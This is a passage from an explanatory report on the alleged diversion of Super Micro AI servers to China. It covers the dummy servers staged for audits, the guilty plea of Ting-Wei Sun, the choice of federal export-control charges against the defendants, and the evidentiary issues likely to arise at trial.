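The larger figure, about $2.5 billion, is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. It includes servers assembled outside the United States, and prosecutors have not said how much of the total reached China.

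The smaller figure covers only American-assembled servers that the group allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say these servers were worth "at least" about $510 million, a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years. This is a minimum for roughly three weeks, not an estimate of the total that reached China.

The only completed diversions that the U.S. Department of Justice valued in its announcement were worth $510 million. News reports often treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, which is understandable because the department accuses the three men of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers. But a conspiracy charge covers what people planned as well as what they did.

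The difference in computing power is large. At the Earthmade case's price of about $281,000 a server, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with a total of 14,500 GPUs, and $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers with 71,000. The true numbers are probably lower, since servers with B200s cost more.

Sales had also sped up, from less than $8 million a week in the $99.7 million quarter to about $170 million a week in the spring of 2025. The buyers may have rushed to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which exporters were due to start following on 15 May 2025 until the Trump administration dropped it days before. Prosecutors have said only that the scheme became "more brazen over time".

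### Holds, leases and the August count

Super Micro's compliance staff became wary of Company-1. As its orders grew, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. A hold works only if staff have the authority to keep it in place. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed, and a compliance officer may find it hard to refuse a founder who sits on the board. In the Georgia case, where the supplier was probably also Super Micro, a hold stopped the order. Prosecutors there have not accused anyone at the supplier of trying to lift it.

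The auditors also needed to know whether Company-1 had enough data-centre space for so many servers. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that it did. A customer's copy of a lease proves little on its own. The auditors could have got a more reliable answer from the landlord or the electricity company. Two thousand servers need about 20 megawatts, and a supply of that size would be hard to fake.

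In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team inspected the servers and counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw dummies, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. The defendants allegedly staged "thousands" of these where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. It is unclear whether all 2,107 were dummies.

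Counting servers can catch a customer who has sent them away and hopes nobody will visit, but not one who expects the visit and fills the warehouse with replicas, because an auditor who only counts sees the same boxes and cases either way. The replicas could have cost far less than the servers. At a hypothetical $1,000 each, 2,107 replicas would have cost about $2.1 million, while the same number of real servers would have cost nearly $600 million at the Earthmade price.

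Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. EconoTimes reported that the indictment describes one auditor as staying with a buyer in South-East Asia. If that buyer was Company-1, the auditor was a guest of the customer under audit, and a better counting method would not have helped much. None of the three defendants is an auditor, and it is unclear what the "friendly" auditor knew.

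The auditors should also have questioned why the servers were in a warehouse. AI servers lose value as newer chips come out, so few honest buyers would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes for long. A customer may have to store new servers while builders finish a data centre, but the auditors could have asked to see the unfinished building.

### The hair dryer and the law-firm assistant

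The next inspectors came from the Commerce Department. In December 2025 they arranged a post-shipment verification, the kind of end-use check that officials make after delivery, at a warehouse rented by Company-1. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker getting ready for it, on 18 December according to EconoTimes, the eve of the inspection. The two men allegedly unpacked some of the dummies from the August audit and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. They then packed the dummies in Super Micro boxes again. (Heat softens the glue, so a sticker can come off in one piece.)

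Checking serial numbers is a better test than counting servers because each number belongs to one machine. An inspector can compare the numbers in the warehouse with the manufacturer's sales records to see whether the customer has substituted other servers. But if the inspector reads the number from a sticker, the check shows only that the sticker is there. Sun and the broker presumably changed the stickers because they expected the officials to look for particular numbers, perhaps different from those the auditors had seen in August.

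ServerNews reports that the stickers came from the real servers, though the Justice Department's announcement does not give their origin. If ServerNews is right, someone must have removed and kept the stickers before the servers went to China. That would suggest the group was already preparing for inspections when it shipped the servers, months before Commerce officials arrived.

Sun was also there to answer questions. According to EconoTimes, he allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to a Commerce officer about the servers. An interview tests whether the people in charge of the goods can give a consistent account of them. A lawyer's assistant has a good reason to attend and speak for the client, but nobody would expect an assistant to know which software the servers run or when they will be installed. The officer could have called the firm to check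 who Sun was, or asked to speak to an engineer.

The deception may not have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the staging as an "attempt" to pass the inspection. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the schemes had deceived federal authorities as well as his compliance team, but he had an interest in making them look hard to detect. A grand jury indicted the three men about three months after the visit, so officials may already have suspected Company-1 when they arranged it. If so, the inspection may have helped prosecutors even if the officer left satisfied, because it produced false statements to a federal officer and explained the scene on the video.

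An unplugged replica could pass both the August and December checks. A working server stores its serial number electronically and can list its GPUs when switched on. Inspectors would need to test only a few machines this way, provided they chose the machines themselves. If every unit in a warehouse were a dummy, testing one would be enough. If half were dummies, five picked at random would include at least one dummy about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

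This faces practical obstacles. A server with eight GPUs can weigh more than 100 kilograms and needs a power supply that many warehouses lack. Inspectors abroad also need the cooperation of the owner and the host government, so they usually have to give notice. They could still open a few cases and look for the GPUs, which are much harder to fake than a sticker. A customer could keep some real servers at the front and steer inspectors towards them, so inspectors should choose which servers to open from the full list of serial numbers.

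### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. But on 8 October he pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts, for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, AsiaOne reported. The March indictment had only the first three, so prosecutors must have added the obstruction count later, perhaps in an information. It is unclear whether Liaw faces it too.

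Sun had pleaded guilty by 9 October, when MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reported the plea from newly unsealed court documents. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be the date of a later version or filing of the agreement, or may be a mistake.

The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors want them, according to EconoTimes. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* noted that the terms of any cooperation were still undisclosed when he entered the plea. He is under home detention in New York, and two accounts at Taishin Bank in Taiwan are frozen. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, which should be after Liaw's trial, so the judge will be able to consider any testimony Sun gives.

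### The case against Liaw

Sun allegedly worked with both Liaw and Chang, so he may be able to tell jurors what each of them knew. Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point out that Sun has a strong reason to please the government before his own sentencing. If he also lied to a federal officer while posing as a law firm's assistant, they can use that to challenge his credibility on cross-examination. Prosecutors will want messages or other records that support his testimony.

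The most vivid evidence in the case concerns people other than Liaw. The cameras recorded Sun and the unnamed broker, and prosecutors attribute the false leases and the "friendly" auditor mainly to Chang. Liaw allegedly acted earlier, steering Company-1's orders and trying to get the holds removed. A sales executive can have an innocent reason to want a large customer's order released, so prosecutors will have to show that Liaw knew the servers were going to China.

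The best evidence for this may be the encrypted messages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants used them to discuss with Company-1's executives and the brokers how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme. If Liaw wrote or received messages about Chinese delivery addresses, he would find it very hard to argue that Company-1 had deceived him. The department's announcement attributes the messages to the defendants as a group and does not quote any, so readers cannot tell from it how many involved Liaw.

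Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so he may never stand trial unless he travels. His absence could help Liaw, whose lawyers can blame Chang without him there to respond. It also makes Sun more useful to prosecutors, because they have no other defendant who could describe the scheme from the inside.

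Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The court released him on a $5 million bond and set his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. On 10 June his lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence. The trial moved to March 2027, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026).

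That date is also in some doubt. On 1 December EconoTimes wrote that Liaw was "due in court" on 3 May 2027, but did not say whether this was for his trial. March is the most recently reported trial date, though the judge may have postponed the trial again.

### Super Micro's legal position

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the indictment does not name it. On the day of the arrests, Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the company was the employer involved. Five days later, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026) said that the company appeared to have been "a victim". In May, its managers told investors that it was "not a defendant or target", according to MarketBeat.

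The grand jury subpoena, which became public the following month, does not necessarily contradict what the managers had told investors. The Justice Department defines a target as someone whom prosecutors have substantial evidence against and regard as a likely defendant. A company can be under investigation without being a target, and grand juries also subpoena witnesses. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, the office prosecuting Liaw subpoenaed documents about him and the other defendants. Prosecutors may therefore have wanted mainly to gather evidence against them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has also subpoenaed documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1.

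In August 2026 the company announced the results of an investigation by its independent directors, who had hired outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged scheme, that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers, or that its published accounts were unreliable.

The first two findings are narrower than they seem. The finding about current managers does not cover Liaw, who had left by then. The second finding could be true even if all of Company-1's servers went to China, because Company-1 may not have been a banned buyer. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment but only "a selection" of the other customers who had bought restricted products. The company also disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules,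 but did not explain what they had done.

An earlier investigation is another reason for caution. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member led a review that covered 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or known of any diversion. If prosecutors have the dates right, the scheme was already under way. The reviewers could not have found it if the 11 transactions included none of Company-1's orders. If one was included, they would presumably have seen the same false documents as the compliance staff.

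Shareholders have since claimed in a civil suit that there was "no way" Cenly Chen, a former chief growth officer, could have been unaware of the illicit sales (Morales, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew*, 2026). The claim is untested, and Chen is not a defendant in the criminal case. Taiwanese prosecutors have separately charged nine people, two of them from Super Micro, over AI server exports (SecurityWeek, *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China*, 2026).

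The American prosecutors' account partly supports Liang's description of Super Micro as a victim, since they accuse the defendants of deceiving its compliance team. But Super Micro also made the sales, and American law can hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit partly for its benefit. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also has a previous export violation involving Iran. Even if prosecutors never charge the company, BIS could seek a civil penalty.

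## Choosing the charges

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers reached China, but in March 2026 they charged each defendant with only three conspiracy counts and charged no one with completing an export. Hon Ning Ho faces 18 counts in a Tampa case in which 400 A100s, worth perhaps $3 million, were allegedly exported. Both sets of prosecutors chose from the same short list of federal crimes. A single shipment usually fits several of them, so the choice depends largely on what prosecutors can prove about each person.

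### Illegal export and smuggling

The most serious export charge is a wilful violation of ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. For an unlicensed export, prosecutors must prove that the chips needed a licence for their real destination, that nobody had one, and that the defendant wilfully exported them or helped to do so.

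ECRA applies to many people besides the exporter. It forbids buying, storing, financing, forwarding or concealing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so it could apply to someone who hides the evidence months later. Attempting or aiding an illegal export, or conspiring to commit one, carries the same 20-year maximum sentence as the export itself. ECRA also covers re-exports between foreign countries, which could matter in the Super Micro case because Company-1's purchases included servers assembled outside the United States.

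Smuggling carries up to 10 years in prison. The U.S. Code's *§ 554. Smuggling goods from the United States* makes it a crime to "fraudulently or knowingly" send, or try to send, goods out of the country contrary to any law or regulation. Anyone who buys, sells, hides or helps to transport the goods before they leave is also guilty if they know the export will be illegal.

Prosecutors can base a smuggling count on the missing licence or on another broken rule, such as the duty to file a truthful export declaration. An exporter who knowingly declares GPUs as "adapters" has broken that duty wherever the GPUs end up. Jurors may therefore convict on the smuggling count even if they have doubts about the Chinese buyer or the chip's classification. The count also requires proof only that the exporter acted "knowingly", whereas ECRA requires proof of wilfulness.

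Federal prosecutors regularly bring charges under section 554, the smuggling statute. TRAC, a research group that collects federal court data, counted 180 prosecutions and 140 convictions under it in fiscal 2026, with data up to March. That is far more than the number of known AI chip cases.

But section 554 is narrower than ECRA. The goods must be leaving the United States, so section 554 does not cover a server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to China. It also covers concealment only "prior to exportation". The relabelling in New Jersey fits that description, but the hair-dryer work in the Super Micro case does not, because the real servers had allegedly left months earlier.

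### False papers and false answers

Knowingly filing a false export declaration in the government's Automated Export System, or knowingly failing to file one, is a crime under Title 13, section 305, with a maximum of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine per violation. To prove a false filing, prosecutors need the filing, proof of the true facts and proof that the defendant knew the filing was false. They do not have to show that the goods needed a licence.

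The general false-statement law, Title 18, section 1001, also has a five-year maximum. It covers wilful lies in matters before a federal agency if they are "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. Sun's alleged answers to the Commerce officer would easily qualify, though the March indictment had no separate false-statement count.

A lie to a supplier is harder to charge under section 1001, because the supplier is a private company. ECRA partly fills this gap by forbidding false statements that reach officials "indirectly through any other person" in connection with an export. A customer may therefore be liable for a false end-user certificate if the supplier passes its contents on to the government. ECRA also treats statements as continuing in effect, so an exporter who truthfully told the Commerce Department in a licence application that the servers would stay in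 Malaysia must notify the department in writing on learning that they will not.

Prosecutors can charge a group that deceives officials with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison under Title 18, section 371. They must prove that the group agreed to obstruct a lawful government function by deceit and that at least one step was taken towards carrying out the agreement. They do not have to prove that the government lost money. The agreement must be aimed at the government, so staging dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection would be enough, but fooling Super Micro's compliance staff would not be enough by itself. The charge might hold even if some of the servers did not need a licence, since people can obstruct an inspection of lawful goods.

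Obstruction charges usually concern what people do once they expect officials to ask questions. One of the broadest obstruction laws, Title 18, section 1519, carries up to 20 years in prison for falsifying or concealing a record, document or "tangible object" to impede a federal investigation or an agency's work, even if the investigation has not begun. In a case about a fisherman accused of throwing undersized fish overboard, the Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information. False leases and serial-number stickers would therefore fit this law more easily than an empty server case.

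Some other obstruction offences have a five-year maximum. AsiaOne describes the fourth count in Sun's plea as a conspiracy to obstruct justice. It is unclear which law that count falls under, and therefore how much it adds to his possible sentence.

### Agreements and money

Agreeing to commit a crime is itself a crime, so conspiracy charges can apply to people who never handled a chip and to shipments that never left. In the Georgia case, according to the US Department of Justice, neither of the orders it described went through. The alleged agreement, together with steps such as the signed certificates and the $20 million payment, would still support a conviction. Prosecutors could perhaps have charged an attempt, but they would have had to prove that the men went well beyond preparation, and the supplier stopped them before it delivered anything.

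ECRA has its own conspiracy clause, which carries the full 20-year maximum sentence. Section 554 has none, so prosecutors must charge conspiracy to smuggle under section 371, the general conspiracy law, which has a five-year maximum. Manhattan prosecutors cited that five-year maximum for the Super Micro defendants.

The U.S. Department of Justice listed a maximum of 10 years in prison for the same charge when it announced the case against Fanyue Gong in Texas. The difference is probably because the complaint cites both section 554, under which smuggling carries up to 10 years, and section 371, under which conspiring to smuggle carries up to five.

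Prosecutors can bring a conspiracy case wherever any conspirator took a step to carry out the plan. Gong lives in Brooklyn and Benlin Yuan's office was in Virginia, but both complaints place the offence in Fort Bend County, Texas, where Alan Hsu lives. The Super Micro indictment mentions payments through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Those payments presumably gave Manhattan prosecutors jurisdiction over sales by a Californian company.

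The drawback of a conspiracy charge is that prosecutors must show that each defendant knew the unlawful aim and joined in. A warehouse worker who sticks on labels without understanding why is therefore not guilty of conspiracy.

Money laundering under Title 18, section 1956, carries up to 20 years in prison. In its best-known form, a person handles the proceeds of listed crimes, including smuggling under section 554, to hide the money or finance more crime. Prosecutors must trace the money to a listed crime and prove that the defendant knew it came from something illegal.

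The same law forbids sending money into or out of the United States to promote a listed crime, even if the money is clean. This suits chip cases because the buyers often pay in advance. The law could cover the $3.89 million that allegedly came from China in the Tampa case even if it was not criminal proceeds when it arrived. Prosecutors can also charge each transfer separately, which may be why Ho faces nine laundering counts. A related offence, section 1957, covers spending more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds and carries up to 10 years in prison. The Justice Department lists a 20-year maximum for each of Ho's laundering counts, so it is probably using section 1956.

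### The counts in the American cases

Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty to the charges in their row. The Super Micro row shows the March indictment. Sun has pleaded guilty to the three charges in that row and to the later obstruction count. The last column adds up the maximum prison terms for each person.

| Defendants | ECRA | Smuggling | Other charges | Total of maximum terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
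| Geng and Yang | Violation | None | None | 20 years |
| Hsu and Hao Global | None | 1 count | False export information | 15 years (Hsu) |
| Gong | None | Conspiracy; complaint also cites section 554 | None | 5 or 10 years |
| Yuan | Conspiracy | None | None | 20 years |
| Ho | Conspiracy and 4 violations | 3 counts | Laundering conspiracy and 9 laundering counts | 330 years |
| Raymond | Conspiracy and 2 violations | 1 count | Laundering conspiracy and 7 laundering counts | 230 years |
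| Li and Chen | Conspiracy and 1 violation | 1 count | Laundering conspiracy | 70 years |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Conspiracy | Conspiracy | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 30 years |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy | Conspiracy | None | Not announced |
| Lui | Conspiracy | 1 count | Laundering conspiracy | 50 years |

The Tampa and Earthmade cases have the fullest sets of charges. In both, prosecutors say that an American company bought the hardware and received money from abroad, so they can draw on purchase, shipping and bank records. The Tampa indictment also divides the scheme into four exports, which lets prosecutors charge each one separately. Super Micro's alleged sales to Company-1 were much larger and lasted two years. A conspiracy count lets prosecutors present those sales together without proving the route of every server.

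Some of these charges are provisional. Prosecutors first charged Geng, Yang, Gong and Yuan by complaint, and can add counts in an indictment.

An ECRA charge against Hsu looks easy to prove, because his written acknowledgement of the licence rule would have been strong evidence of wilfulness. He probably pleaded guilty to smuggling instead as part of a bargain. He agreed to cooperate, and smuggling carries half the maximum sentence of an ECRA violation. The smuggling charge also fits what he admitted about false shipping papers. Covering Katy News reported maximums of 10 years for the smuggling charge and five for the export charge.

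The smuggling charge carries a lower maximum sentence than an ECRA charge, but it keeps other penalties available. ECRA lets the Commerce Department bar a person from exporting for up to 10 years after a conviction for smuggling, for violating ECRA itself, or under section 371 or 1001. Convictions for money laundering or false export information alone don't allow this ban, so the smuggling count keeps it available. Hao Global also faces a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence, which could be far more than ECRA's $1 million.

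Prosecutors accuse Gong and Yuan of helping the same Hong Kong logistics firm at different stages. Gong's alleged job was to disguise GPUs before they left the country, which is close to the conduct the smuggling law describes. There is also stronger evidence that he knew about the false labels than that he knew a licence was required.

Yuan allegedly agreed to keep the inspectors from mentioning China, and then discussed what his company should tell BIS. If prosecutors can prove this, they will have stronger evidence that he knew about the export controls. The alleged plan to mislead BIS also fits ECRA's ban on false statements during an investigation. This may be why Fox alleged that Yuan acted "knowingly and willfully" and cited ECRA's conspiracy clause. But Fox's affidavit also sets out the smuggling and false-filing laws, so prosecutors may have wanted to arrest Yuan on one clear charge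 and decide on the rest later.

### One shipment, several charges

Hsu's first shipment is a useful example because he has admitted the scheme. He described 60 H100 baseboards as "Computer Servers", and they left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 before going on to Hong Kong without a licence. The table shows which charges such a shipment could support, though prosecutors did not bring most of them against Hsu.

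| Possible charge | What prosecutors would have to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA violation | The boards needed a licence for Hong Kong, and the exporter knew that sending them without one was unlawful | Technical specifications, BIS licence records, onward shipping papers, Hsu's written acknowledgement |
| ECRA conspiracy | At least two people agreed to the unlicensed export | Messages with the buyer, payment instructions |
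| Smuggling | The boards left the United States contrary to a law or regulation, and the exporter knew it | Air waybill, supplier's invoice, the false description |
| False export information | The exporter knowingly put false details into the Automated Export System, or caused an agent to | The electronic filing, instructions to the freight agent |
| False statement | A wilful lie to a federal agency could have affected its decision | The same filing, and a customs officer's testimony about how officials use it |
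| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | At least two people agreed to obstruct export checks by deceit | Messages about what to hide from officials |
| Money laundering | Someone sent money from abroad to promote the smuggling, or handled its proceeds in a forbidden way | Bank records, the purchase order, messages about the payment |
| Obstruction | Someone falsified or hid evidence to impede officials | A later false record or deleted messages; the export alone may not be enough |

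The words "Computer Servers" would not be ideal evidence in a contested case, because an H100 baseboard is the most valuable part of an AI server and a defence lawyer might call the description merely careless. If the filing also gave Singapore as the final destination, prosecutors would have a much clearer lie. They would still need to connect it to the defendant, since freight agents often enter the details.

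Prosecutors can charge several of these crimes over one shipment as long as each requires proof of something the others do not. Adding counts protects them if the evidence for one falls short, but it also gives jurors more to sort through, and a weak count can make an otherwise strong case look overcharged.

### Why the maximum terms can mislead

Ho's maximum terms add up to 330 years, 11 times Liaw's total under the March indictment. Yet the hardware that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case was worth roughly 160 times as much as Ho's two completed exports. The totals mostly reflect how prosecutors divided the conduct into counts. In its Super Micro announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice said it gave the maximums "for informational purposes only".

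Judges can order prison terms to run one after another, but they often let the terms for related crimes run at the same time. The sentencing guidelines also group closely related counts, so nine charges over nine transfers do not produce nine times the recommended sentence. A defendant's role, record and cooperation also affect the sentence.

Whether the defendant evaded "national security controls", which also mattered in the *Shih* case, is less publicised but could make a much bigger difference to the sentence. Evading them usually raises the guidelines' starting level from 14 to 26. For a first offender, before any adjustments, that increases the recommended range from 15–21 months to 63–78 months. The same export guideline can apply to a smuggling conviction, so Hsu's plea does not necessarily lower his starting level.

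Shih lost this argument because BIS had listed national security as a reason for control. In the Texas case, both agents' affidavits give only "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" as the reasons for controlling the GPUs, baseboards and servers, so defence lawyers can argue that the lower level should apply. Prosecutors can answer that BIS wrote the rule expressly to protect national security, a purpose the affidavits also quote. Prosecutors probably have the better argument about why the controls exist, but the guideline's wording leaves room to dispute whether the purpose or the officially listed reason counts.

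## Proving the case in court

As of early December 2026, no American AI chip case was known to have produced a jury verdict, an acquittal, a hung jury or a dismissal. The known convictions, of Alan Hsu, his company and Ting-Wei Sun, came from guilty pleas. The case against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in Houston came closest to a trial, but the judge postponed the 15 June 2026 start date. Defence lawyers have therefore had little chance to test the government's evidence before a jury, but the court papers and some older rulings show where they are likely to attack it.

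### What the defendant knew

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that people act wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they do not know which law it breaks. An exporter who has never heard of ECCN 4A090 can therefore be guilty. In *Shih*, the Ninth Circuit described wilfulness more narrowly, as knowing that the export needed a licence. The difference could matter to a warehouse worker who knew a shipment was falsely labelled but thought the purpose was to evade customs duty.

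Messages are most useful to prosecutors when the writer mentions the law. In the Georgia case, Stanley Zheng took 28 minutes to object to Matthew Kelly's draft note about selling GPUs to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). He allegedly warned that it would draw the government's attention to an "embargo [sic] violation". That warning is stronger evidence than his demand for secrecy, because a businessman can have lawful reasons to keep a deal quiet. It also makes it hard for Kelly to claim that nobody had told him. The exchange is weak evidence against Tommy English, however, because it took place on WeChat between Zheng and Kelly.

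False papers prove that somebody wanted to hide something, though not necessarily an illegal export. A trader might conceal a customer from competitors or the tax authorities. The papers are stronger evidence if the lie would matter under export law. In the Texas case, a member of a group chat explained in June 2025 how to fill in the compliance forms for the GPUs that BIS had detained. Fox wrote that the modules were to be listed as for "domestic use in US, stock for maintenance services", and the servers as for research in fields such as electric vehicles and healthcare.

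Another document in the Texas case included a question for an American lawyer about whether the "path of transaction we designed" would violate the EAR. The defence could argue that people who ask whether a plan is legal are trying to obey the law. But the same document listed contracts and invoices that did not exist and that someone would have to supply. Yuan wrote neither the document nor the advice on the forms, but he replied the next day with a summary of what BIS wanted, so he had probably read at least some of the document.

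A warning can also prove knowledge if the defendant ignores it. English allegedly tried a second Thai company after the supplier had questioned the first, and suppliers' warnings helped to convict Wu. Future prosecutors may have a similar document to show that a customer knew of the new BIS rule. In November 2026 Nvidia warned its customers that the rule could expose them to legal action for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

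Middlemen can most plausibly plead ignorance, because each sees only part of the deal. When one of Yuan's superiors needed space for what turned out to be 85 A100s, he told Yuan that he was "doing a favor for a friend". Yuan asked whether they were GPU servers and how long they would stay. Three weeks later, after BIS had stopped the shipment, the superior said the matter was "too risky" and told Yuan not to look into it.

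Prosecutors often answer such a defence with the doctrine of wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the doctrine applies to people who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. The superior's instruction is weak evidence of wilful blindness because it shows what the superior wanted Yuan to do, and it came after the GPUs had left Yuan's office. The doctrine is also better suited to proving knowledge of facts, such as where a crate is going, than knowledge of the law.

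Yuan could also argue that he joined too late, because agents had removed the New Jersey GPUs eight days before he allegedly became involved. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003). It held that a drug conspiracy did not end just because police had seized the drugs without the conspirators' knowledge, so people who joined afterward could be guilty. Prosecutors still have to prove that Yuan agreed to an illegal export, not merely to help a business partner recover its property.

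### Whether the goods needed a licence

For most Nvidia data-centre chips, prosecutors can prove the classification with published specifications. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The A100's is only 4 per cent above it, but the chip also meets an alternative test that Fox cites, which requires a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. To dispute the classification, a defence expert would have to show that Nvidia overstated its chips' performance.

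Proving which chips were in the box can be harder. BIS could not identify the model of 23 baseboards detained in New Jersey because someone had altered the labels. It also could not determine the ECCN of 14 boxes of H200s detained there because it did not know their specifications. This is a small problem for prosecutors, since the same affidavit lists H200 GPUs under 4A090.a without qualification. They can have an engineer examine the goods before trial, or rely on the 91 H200 baseboards that agents did identify. If the goods have already left the country, prosecutors need the supplier's invoices and serial numbers, and proof that the same goods were in the shipment.

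The false descriptions don't change the chips' classification, but they can help show the motive of whoever chose them. The later papers for the 85 A100s called them "PCIE Modules", components that often fall under EAR99 or another ECCN with lighter controls, according to Fox. A jury could reasonably infer that whoever picked that name knew which descriptions would attract attention.

The date of a shipment can matter more than the chip's specifications. The 2022 rule's criteria also included how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia designed the A800 to fall below that threshold. The chips in the Georgia case included A800s, Gerut reported. When the three men allegedly began planning in May 2023, a seller could lawfully send A800s to most customers in China. Messages from that summer about A800s are therefore weak evidence of a crime, though the same messages about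 A100s could be strong evidence.

For a few weeks that autumn, the answer may have depended on the seller, because the revised controls applied to Nvidia before they applied to other exporters. Sales to Chinese companies' offices in other countries caused confusion for longer. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales had always needed a licence, but officials in the Trump administration disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A defendant who sold chips to a Chinese company's Singapore office in 2025 could cite that disagreement as evidence that they honestly misunderstood the rule and did not break it wilfully. The known American prosecutions avoid this problem because they concern chips allegedly bound for China itself.

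### Whether China was the real destination

The shipments in the Los Angeles case were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors accept that neither destination required a licence at the time, EconoTimes reported. The defence can therefore argue that the American seller shipped the servers lawfully and the Malaysian buyer later decided to resell them. If jurors think that may be true, they should acquit the seller of the unlicensed export to China. Prosecutors must show that, when the seller shipped the servers, it knew or intended that they would go to China.

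Evidence from before the export is the most useful for proving what the seller knew. In the Tampa case, the defendants allegedly found customers in China before they ordered the GPUs. Records of the onward journey can prove that servers reached China, but not what the seller knew when the servers left California. Prosecutors therefore need both kinds of evidence, or a witness who can connect them.

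Prosecutors may have difficulty using the email in which one of Greg Lui's alleged conspirators told a Malaysian official about the 27 servers. They can normally use one conspirator's statement against another only if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to further it. Telling an official where the servers went does not obviously further a plan to hide it. Prosecutors might argue that the email was meant to satisfy the Malaysian authorities so that the business could continue, and Earthmade's receipt of payments until October would support that argument. If that argument fails, they may need the email's author to testify.

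Proving that the stated destination was false also does not prove that the chips were going to China. According to Fox, an employee of the Shenzhen technology company had used his Chinese passport at the German consulate in China to register the German firm named on the first papers for the 85 A100s. When the destination changed to Taiwan, a Singapore company signed the end-user certificates. Jurors could easily conclude that the German sale was invented, but to conclude that the GPUs were going to China, they would also need the evidence that Yuan's company was storing them for the Hong Kong logistics firm.

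### The H200 decision and the new licence rule

President Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China did not remove the licence requirement, so exporting the chips there without a licence is still illegal. Even a complete repeal would probably not have ended the older cases. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), which concerned wartime price controls, the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute people for breaking a regulation it had since revoked.

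The policy change does give the defence an argument. The H100 and A100 also fall below both limits in BIS's January 2026 rule, so every chip that agents identified in the Texas case now has a possible lawful route to China. Jurors may wonder why someone should go to prison over goods that the government is willing to let others sell for a 25 per cent share. Prosecutors can reply that the new route requires a named customer and an independent test of the chips, and that the people in this scheme allegedly hid both the customer and the chips. The defence's argument is less useful to Yih-Shyan Liaw, because the servers in the Super Micro case included B200s, which exceed the limits.

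Lawyers for one of the two Houston defendants argued that the president's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026 the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to hand over non-public White House material on the relaxed policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. He had indicated that failing to produce the material would justify dismissing the case. The department asked him to reconsider and said the communications were privileged.

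On 15 June the judge withdrew his demand for the White House documents. In one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their obligations without them, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. That removed the immediate threat of dismissal. It is unclear whether the court has set a new trial date.

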